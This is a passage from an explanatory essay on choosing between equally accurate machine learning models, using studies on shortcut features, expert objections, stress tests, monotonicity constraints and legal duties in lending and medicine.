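Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran a well-known test of this in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was trained on the original posts and relied partly on accidental clues, such as words in the email headers. The other was trained on the same posts with many of these words removed. The first classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts from the same source, and the second on 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, their accuracy fell to 57.3% and 69.0%.

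The researchers showed online workers the words that had most influenced each classifier on a few posts, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Between 68% and 89% of the workers picked the second classifier, depending on the method used to choose the posts and words. They had no training in machine learning, yet most of them made a better choice than someone relying on the validation scores would have.

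However, the task was easy in two ways. The workers knew they had to choose between two models, so they could look for differences. The clues were also words, and it takes no expertise to see that "posting" has little to do with religion.

In another test, the same researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing which parts of the images the classifier used, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

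Later tests gave less encouraging results. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked people to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was good enough to sell. The participants saw its predictions, along with images highlighted to show what it had used. They failed to identify the faulty classifiers from the highlighting, and relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right. A model that uses a shortcut can pass this kind of review because its answers are right on the available images.

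In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then studied faults that the reviewer doesn't know to look for. They planted clues in the training images, such as a text tag or a slight blur, and checked that the networks relied on them. They found three kinds of explanation, including highlighting, ineffective at revealing this reliance when the reviewer didn't know what the clue was. Blur was especially hard to find because it has no location to highlight. Some methods also indicated that a network relied on a planted clue when it didn't, so a reviewer could reject a sound model as well as accept a bad one.

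Doctors seem to have this problem too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients who had trouble breathing. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time. They then got advice from a standard model or a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

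| Advice | Change in clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with highlighted X-ray | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with highlighted X-ray | −9.1 points |

The highlighting recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this gain was not statistically significant. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, cites other studies in which faulty algorithms misled clinicians, and notes that junior clinicians tend to defer to the model. He argues that clinicians can't tell when to overrule a model if they don't know whether its inputs agree with medical knowledge. But he accepts that a transparent model won't necessarily work well in other settings.

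Highlighting is a weak form of transparency because it doesn't identify which feature in the highlighted area affected the network's output. A bright patch over the spine could mean a fracture or the thin bones of an old patient. A rule list names its features, which makes them easier for an expert to judge, but the names may not be enough. The rule about asthma and pneumonia was easy to read, but only someone who knew that hospitals sent asthmatics to intensive care could explain why it was dangerous.

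### Features that experts had overlooked

Experts can also be wrong to doubt a feature. In breast cancer, specialists had neglected a useful signal in the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. Pathologists grade a tumour from the cancer cells alone, including how abnormal their nuclei are and how many cells are dividing.

Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, used a program to measure 6,642 features of the cancer cells and the stroma. They built a model from the images of 248 Dutch patients and tested it on 328 patients in Vancouver. Its score predicted survival in both groups, even after they accounted for the standard clinical measures. Three features of the stroma were more strongly linked to survival than the model's cancer-cell features.

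With 6,642 features and 248 patients, a program will find many impressive links by chance, so the results from the Vancouver patients are the important evidence. Amgad, Hodge and colleagues (2024) found further support in *A Population-Level Digital Histologic Biomarker for Enhanced Prognosis of Invasive Breast Cancer*, where they tested another score built from breast tissue on three independent groups of patients. The score predicted survival better than the pathologists' grades, largely because of features of the stroma and immune cells. A pathologist who had rejected the 2011 model because the stroma isn't part of the grading system would have discarded useful information.

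The evidence on knee pain is less settled. Black patients report more pain than white patients whose X-rays receive the same standard grade for arthritis severity, so some doctors suspected causes outside the knee, such as stress. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported rather than the grade a radiologist would give. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43%. They concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

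*The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) shows why such a result needs careful checking. The researchers used knee X-rays from the same large arthritis project to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although neither beans nor beer leaves a mark on the knee. The networks had picked up other information in the images that was linked to diet. Pierson and colleagues may still be right, since pain, unlike diet, could plausibly have a cause in the knee. But predicting an outcome from an X-ray is not enough to show that its cause is visible there.

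A signal can be real even if nobody can say what it is. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors knew of no way to do this. In *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues did the same with another network, which was right on 86.5% of held-out images and 78.6% of images from a separate source. The drop suggests that part of what the network had learned was specific to the first collection, but most of its ability carried over.

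Researchers can sometimes identify the signal a model uses. Rudin and colleagues studied a widely used network that predicts breast cancer years in advance from mammograms, and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. Radiologists had not recognised this subtle asymmetry as a long-range warning sign. The team then built a much simpler model based on the asymmetry. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the simple model had an AUC of 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71 for the original. The two models did not quite tie, but radiologists can now examine the asymmetry and judge it for themselves.

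We can't estimate from these cases how often a rejected feature is sound. In most of them, specialists had overlooked the feature rather than examined and rejected it. Researchers are also more likely to publish a surprising signal that held up than one that failed. Radiologists would have been right to reject the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays, which was also a surprising signal. To estimate the rate, someone would have to record experts' objections before testing the models elsewhere, then count how many of the rejected features kept working.

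### What experts do well and badly

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied the related question of whether experts predict better than simple formulas. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and the formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

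*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares a university admissions committee's ratings of 111 graduate students with a simple formula. The committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with professors' ratings of the same students a few years later. Adding up test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because it covers only admitted students and so leaves out the applicants the committee thought weakest.

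Dawes still saw a role for experts in building models. He thought people were good at choosing which inputs matter and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. His formula worked because somebody who understood universities had chosen the three measures and knew that higher was better for each.

The dementia and prostate studies support him, since in both, models did worse when their monotonicity constraints contradicted the experts. The apartment experiments support the other half of his claim. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made better estimates than people without one, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions. An expert who says that a later cancer stage can't improve survival therefore deserves more attention than one who says that a patient's predicted risk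 feels too high.

Experts disagree even on questions within their field. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 American pathologists examine slides that a panel of three specialists had already diagnosed. The pathologists agreed with the panel in 75.3% of readings overall. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The two neurologists in the dementia study also differed widely in how willing they were to follow the same rule lists.

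A builder who asks only one expert may therefore end up with a model that the next expert rejects. Asking several helps if they make different mistakes. If each expert were right about a feature 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority of five would be right 84% of the time. But specialists learn from the same textbooks, so the gain is probably smaller. For example, five pathologists in 2010 might all have dismissed the stroma.

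### Which objections deserve the most weight?

Meehl described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula because it doesn't account for the injury, and we understand how a broken leg keeps people at home.

In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it, and that more of their corrections are wrong than right. A model builder therefore needs a way to tell which of the experts' objections are good.

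An expert who can explain how a feature's link to the outcome will break should get more weight than one who is only surprised by the feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts review 100 unfamiliar features, of which 20 will fail in use. The experts are surprised by 16 of the 20 that will fail and 60 of the 80 that won't. Only 16 of the 76 surprising features, or 21%, will fail, barely more than the 20% of all features that will. Now suppose that the experts can explain how the link would break for ten of the features that will fail and five of those that won't. Ten of those 15 features, or 67%, will fail. Surprise is therefore weak evidence when most unfamiliar features are surprising. Explained objections are stronger evidence, but a builder who acts only on them will miss some failures, in this example half of them.

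Adding a fitting detail to an explanation can also make it more convincing while making it less probable. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. 85% of people said Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An expert's account of how a feature will fail may likewise sound better with every step, even though each step is one more thing that could be wrong.

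So it matters that the builder can check the mechanism an expert proposes. A radiologist who thinks a network is reading the lettering on an X-ray predicts that swapping the letters will change the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues caught their network this way. A doctor who says that intensive care explains the low death rate among asthmatics predicts a higher rate wherever asthmatics get ordinary care. The factory's engineers can predict that the parts count will stop working when technicians stop inspecting the machines. An eye doctor who says only that a retina can't reveal a person's sex gives the builder nothing to test except whether the network predicts sex accurately, and it has already done so on images from a separate source.

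## What should decide between tied models?

The most direct way to test an expert's explanation of how a feature will fail is to score the tied models on data from the conditions the expert describes. Without such data, the builder has to change the model or weigh the risks.

### Data from another place or period

Suppose two models each classify 90% of 1,000 held-out patients from one hospital correctly. The builder then tests both on 400 patients from a second hospital, where the larger model gets 352 right (88%) and the simpler one 312 (78%). Exactly one model is right for 80 of these patients, the larger one for 60 and the simpler one for 20. Eighty fair coin tosses would split that unevenly about once in 100,000 tries, so the models are no longer tied. The builder can choose the larger one without taking a view on simplicity. Records from a later year at the first hospital could be used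 instead of the second hospital's.

If a shortcut stops working and a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 50%, testing it on 30 new patients is usually enough to detect the drop. Suppose the builder keeps the model only if it gets at least 22 of the 30 right. A model that is still 90% accurate will fail this test less than 1% of the time, and one that has dropped to 50% will pass it less than 1% of the time. Detecting a difference of one or two points would take thousands of patients, but the expert is rarely worried about a difference that small.

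Outside data should therefore be the first tie-breaker wherever they exist. They can show whether experts were right to object to a feature. They can also mislead, because some shortcuts work at the second hospital too, as they did for the COVID-19 networks. If the builder uses the outside data to choose among many models, the final check will need another dataset.

### Stress tests

A builder without outside data can often imitate the conditions that worry the expert. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The first compares a model's accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. The second scores the model on data that has been altered or collected differently. The third changes a detail of a single case that shouldn't affect the prediction and checks whether it does, as when researchers swapped the letters on chest X-rays.

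These tests can distinguish between models that tie on validation data. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image network 50 times, changing only the random starting point. On ordinary photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

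The same thing happened with ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test images, and the smaller number of new images was not enough to explain the difference. A clinic with that camera would have good reason to choose among the ten, but it could not use the standard test results to do so.

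A stress test is useful only if it resembles conditions the model will face. All 50 image networks did badly on pixelated photographs, so even the best of them would be unfit for a job involving such photographs, and the result hardly matters for other jobs. One test also can't substitute for the rest. When D'Amour and colleagues ran a series of stress tests on 100 language networks, success on one test was usually only weakly related to success on another. The builder therefore needs the expert's objection to decide which test to run.

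Missing data are easy to simulate. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) presents a tool for comparing near-tied decision trees when particular features are unavailable. A clinic that can't always run a certain blood test could use the tool to find a tree that performs well without the result.

Tied models can also be compared against existing practice. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, propose a measure called relative accuracy, which is the share of the cases a medical protocol gets right that the model also gets right. Suppose a protocol is right about 60 of 100 patients, and two models are each right about 80. Model A is right about 57 of the protocol's 60 and Model B about 51, so their relative accuracies are 95% and 85%. A hospital that replaced the protocol with Model B would misdiagnose nine patients whom the protocol gets right,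 compared with three under Model A.

Sirocchi and colleagues tried the measure on two neural networks that predict diabetes, one of which they had trained to give extra weight to cases that the public health guidelines get right. The usual scores didn't clearly favour either network, but the one trained this way had the higher relative accuracy, as we would expect.

Relative accuracy ignores the patients the protocol gets wrong. Model B gets 29 of those 40 right, and Model A gets 23. When two models are tied overall, the one with the higher relative accuracy always corrects fewer of the protocol's mistakes. A hospital might still prefer that model because new errors are harder to defend than old ones, but the model wouldn't help more patients.

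### Refitting without the disputed feature

If an expert objects to a feature, the builder can delete it, retrain the model and compare the scores. Unlike shuffling, this shows whether other features can replace the disputed one.

In the factory example, the three sensors together predict repair costs as well as the parts count does. The factory can therefore delete the parts count, which the engineers object to, and refit the model without losing accuracy, although the new model has three features instead of one.

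D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a published network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The versions had nearly equal scores. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test that most patients have in the morning, but they order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer monitoring. The time of a test therefore partly reflects the doctors' judgment, and that link could change with a hospital's routine. When the researchers shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, the versions' scores fell by different amounts.

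To address the objection to timestamps, the researchers retrained the network without them in a preliminary experiment, and it was just as accurate on the original held-out records. But the choice of blood tests can also reveal a doctor's concern, so the retrained network may still use the same shortcut. The builder should repeat the stress test on the retrained network.

If the score falls after refitting without the feature, the feature contained information that the others lack, but that doesn't show it is safe to use. In the factory, the parts count may reflect cracks that the existing sensors can't detect, but it will still be useless once inspections stop. The engineers should look for what the feature was indirectly measuring. If they find that it was cracks, they can add a crack detector, which will keep working after the technicians have gone.

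### Constraints from experts

Domingos proposed using knowledge of the subject to restrict models, as an alternative to the second razor. A monotonicity constraint applies this knowledge when experts accept a feature but object to the direction of its effect.

A tree-building program tries many splits at each step and keeps the one that improves the fit most. Suppose a bank requires that the predicted risk of default never fall as debt rises. The program can split borrowers at a debt of 20,000 if 8% of those below and 12% of those above default. It then tries splitting the upper group at 50,000, but there 13% of those below and 6% of those above default, perhaps because only wealthy people can borrow that much. The program has to discard this split, even if it would improve the fit more than any other.

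Later splits on other features could break the rule indirectly. *A Unified Framework for Knowledge Intensive Gradient Boosting* (Kokel, Odom and colleagues, 2020) explains how XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM, prevent this. After the split into 8% and 12%, the program sets a limit halfway between them, at 10%. Later predictions in the low-debt branch can't go above 10%, and those in the high-debt branch can't go below it. If every tree's output in a boosted model rises with debt, the total does too.

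The limit can exclude predictions that respect the bank's rule as well. Suppose that 14% of unemployed borrowers with low debts default, and 20% of those with high debts. Predicting those rates would follow the rule, but this tree can't predict more than 10% for the first group. Later trees in a boosted model may correct some of the error. Constraints can also stop a tree from growing. XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints* explains that some settings consider only a limited number of candidate splits. A constraint may eliminate all of them, which leaves the tree shallower than it needs to be.

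The loss of accuracy is usually small. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public credit datasets, using three boosting programs. On large datasets, the constraints typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.2%. The loss reached 2% to 3% on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many features. A 2.9% loss would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.777. Koklev looked at the training data when deciding which features to constrain, and left a feature unconstrained if the evidence about its direction was mixed. A bank that took its constraints from an expert without checking them against data might lose more accuracy.

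Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) point out in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* that when the data contradict a constraint, the best permitted fit is usually flat. Suppose two equally large groups have default rates of 10% and 20%, but the constraint requires the second group's risk to be no higher than the first's. The best the model can do is predict 15% for both, which is the same as ignoring the feature. If the constraint is false, the model loses real information, and its validation score will often get worse, as it did with the reversed constraints in the dementia study.

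A true constraint can have the same effect when the data are misleading. In the earlier pneumonia example, 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. If one patient in ten has asthma and we require that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the model will predict 9.5% for everybody. This is safer than predicting 5% for asthmatics, but it is less than half the risk they would face without intensive care. The constraint prevents the model from treating asthma as protective, but the size of the risk still has to come from other data or a doctor's estimate.

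Kokel and colleagues offer a compromise for rules that have exceptions. Shipping prices generally rise with distance, but a trucking company may charge less for a long trip that takes the driver home. Their method adds a penalty when a split contradicts the expert, and a setting called λ controls the penalty's strength. Suppose the short trips in a split average $12 and the long ones $10, with ten trips on each side. If λ is 5, the method moves each prediction by 50 cents, to $11.50 and $10.50. With 100 trips on each side, it moves them by only 5 cents, so the expert's advice counts for less as the data grow. That is sensible when noise caused the contradiction, but wrong for the asthma problem, because more records from the same hospital would only strengthen the misleading pattern.

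Constraints are most useful when data are scarce. Altendorf and colleagues trained models on 1 to 50 examples from each of five datasets and found the clearest gains with fewer than ten. On the dataset about survival after breast cancer surgery, however, methods that used no expert knowledge did better even with the smallest samples.

If experts think a short model leaves out an important feature, they can also require the model to include it. Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning*, studied treatments for appendicitis in patients with several long-term illnesses. Six clinicians rated 28 illnesses by how much they might affect the choice of treatment or its results. The researchers forced the nine highest-rated illnesses into the model and used the lasso to select from the rest. The clinicians' agreement was 0.62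 (1 is perfect), so another group of clinicians might have chosen a somewhat different set.

### Searching the near-tied models

Constraints work best when experts can state their requirements in advance, but experts often notice a problem only when they see a finished model. The builder then has to add a requirement, retrain and show them the next model, which may have another fault. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck, and propose to avoid it by finding all the good models first.

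TreeFARMS, the program that Xin and colleagues introduced, does this for small decision trees. Newer programs do it for additive models and for scoring systems, in which a user adds up a few points. Once the list exists, a simple loop can keep only the models that meet a requirement. A court that rejected both age and sex, for instance, could take the smallest of the 33 Broward County trees that use neither. If the list contains no acceptable model, the court must relax a requirement, accept a lower score or try another kind of model.

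Experts can explore the list with TimberTrek, which displays near-tied trees, or use GAM Changer to redraw the curves of an additive model. Finding the whole set takes much longer than finding one good model, but Rudin and colleagues report that it takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size. They suggest training complex models first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match that accuracy with simple models built by modern methods. If users find a fault in the simple model, the last step is to search for the whole set of near-tied models.

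The search gives the experts more models to choose from, but it has two weaknesses. It covers only the chosen class of models, so a court that looks only at small trees may miss an acceptable additive model. The program also ranks all the models on the same data, so a model that uses a shortcut can rank near the top if the shortcut works throughout those data, and the experts still have to know to look for it.

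### Choosing a model for the story it tells

People can also abuse the freedom to choose among near-tied models. A company that wants to show that its decisions don't depend on age can search for an accurate model in which age looks unimportant. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *X-Hacking*, tested how easy this is on 23 datasets. They measured importance with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the features. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary random forest, noted its most important feature, and then looked for a model with good accuracy in which that feature was no longer among the top three.

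An off-the-shelf package searched for models for an hour on each dataset, without regard to the features. On about a third of the datasets, it found no model that both beat the forest and demoted the feature. On another third, nearly every model that beat the forest also demoted the feature. A search that aimed for both goals succeeded on 15 of the 23 datasets within an hour, and on 14 of them in under six minutes. The direction of a feature's effect could also change. On a heart disease dataset, greater height lowered the predicted risk in several models that beat the forest, but raised it or had no effect in others.

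In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse the apparent effect of a feature only when it shared information with other features. They present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice.

An explanation can also be false. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) mentions two credit models that make identical predictions, although the explanation for one points to gender and the other to income and tax payments. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can mislead explanation methods in this way, and that common checks then rate the false explanations highly. The paper's own check detected every such manipulation in its tests. Refitting without a feature is a stronger safeguard against its direct use, because the model never receives that column.

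A builder who requires a model that experts accept is also choosing partly by its features, so it matters when the requirement was set and who knows about the alternatives. The builder should write down the requirement and the reason for it before looking at the models, then report how many models were nearly tied and which features they relied on. A reviewer with access to the data can run a similar search and check whether the reported feature importance is typical or extreme among the near-tied models.

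### How likely does failure have to be?

Sometimes no outside data exist, removing the feature lowers the score, and the expert still expects the feature to fail. The builder then has to weigh the benefit of the simple model against the risk that the expert is right.

Suppose a simple model and a larger one are both right 90% of the time. The simple model relies on a disputed feature, and if that feature fails, its accuracy will drop to 50%. The larger model doesn't use the feature. The users think simplicity is worth one point of accuracy, so they would accept a simple model at 89% in place of a complex one at 90%. If p is the chance that the feature fails, the simple model is worth

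90(1 − p) + 50p + 1 = 91 − 40p

and the larger model is worth 90. The two are equal when 40p = 1, so the larger model is better once the chance of failure exceeds 2.5%. In general, the break-even chance is the value of simplicity divided by the accuracy lost if the feature fails.

The table shows how the answer moves when we change one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of failure |
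|---|---|
| No change | 2.5% |
| Simplicity is worth four points | 10% |
| The simple model drops only to 80% | 10% |
| The larger model also suffers, dropping to 80% | 3.3% |
| The extra errors do five times as much harm as ordinary ones | 0.5% |
| The feature fails at once, but staff notice a tenth of the way through the model's use and switch to the larger model | About 20% |

The last row shows the value of monitoring. A shop that predicts next week's sales will soon see if a model has failed and can replace it, so trying the simple one carries little risk. A bank that predicts defaults over five years may not find out until it has made thousands of bad loans.

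The expert's opinion affects the choice by changing p, the chance that the feature will fail. Suppose that, without any objection, p is 1% for a feature of this kind, which is below 2.5%, so the users would choose the simple model. In the earlier invented example, experts were surprised by 80% of the features that later failed and 75% of those that didn't. Surprise therefore raises p only to about 1.1%, and the simple model is still the better choice. But the experts could explain how the link would break for half of the features that failed and only one in 16 of the others. An explained objection is eight times as common for a feature that will fail, so it raises p to about 7.5%, and the larger model becomes the better choice.

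With these figures, an objection changes the decision if the expert is at least about two and a half times as likely to raise it against a feature that will fail as against a sound one. The expert doesn't have to be right most of the time, because the possible loss is 40 times the benefit of simplicity. Even after the explained objection, the feature has a 92.5% chance of working. If simplicity were worth four points, the same objection would not change the decision.

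The calculation helps even though nobody will know these numbers exactly, because it lets the users see which number they disagree about. If everyone puts the chance of failure between 5% and 20%, they can choose the larger model without agreeing on a figure.

### Legal and supervisory demands

The law can settle a tie before anyone considers simplicity. In 2022, Black and colleagues argued that when several models are about equally accurate, rules on disparate impact put pressure on American lenders to look for the least discriminatory one. A practice has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. A lender can hardly defend a model with that effect as necessary if an equally accurate one does less harm.

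The federal position has since changed. In April 2025, an executive order directed US agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its fair-lending regulation. A lender therefore can't assume the argument from 2022 still describes its federal duties, and it may have separate duties under state law.

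Other rules favour models that a firm can explain. According to Koklev, banks must validate and document their models, and be able to explain them to supervisors, if they use their own default predictions to calculate their required capital. For certain automated credit decisions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires firms to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. These rules don't necessarily favour the smallest model, since a one-feature model based on postcodes may be harder to justify than a longer one based on income and debts.

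Near-ties also make it harder to justify a decision to the person it affects. If one model rejects a loan applicant and an equally accurate one would have accepted them, the bank can't defend its choice of model by accuracy alone. Woźnica and colleagues cite an argument that such disagreements conflict with the EU AI Act, if the Act is read as requiring high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific individuals as well as for the whole dataset. "We chose the model with fewer features" would be a weak answer to a rejected applicant unless the bank could also explain why those features were the right ones.

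### An order of steps

The cheapest and most informative checks should come first:

1. Before comparing models, write down which inputs the law or the experts rule out, which directions of effect they require, and how much accuracy simplicity is worth.
2. Run a paired test to see whether the models are really tied. If more cases are cheap, collect them.
3. Score the models on data from another place or period, and on stress tests based on the experts' objections. If one model is clearly better under the conditions of use, choose it.
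4. Refit without the disputed feature, or constrain its effect if only the direction is wrong. If the score holds, use the refitted model.
5. If the score falls, find out what information the feature carried and try to measure it directly. Search the near-tied models for one that meets the requirements.
6. If every acceptable model scores lower, estimate the chance that the feature will fail and compare it with the break-even chance, counting the lost accuracy against the acceptable model.
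7. If several models are still equally good, choose the one that its users find easiest to understand and check.
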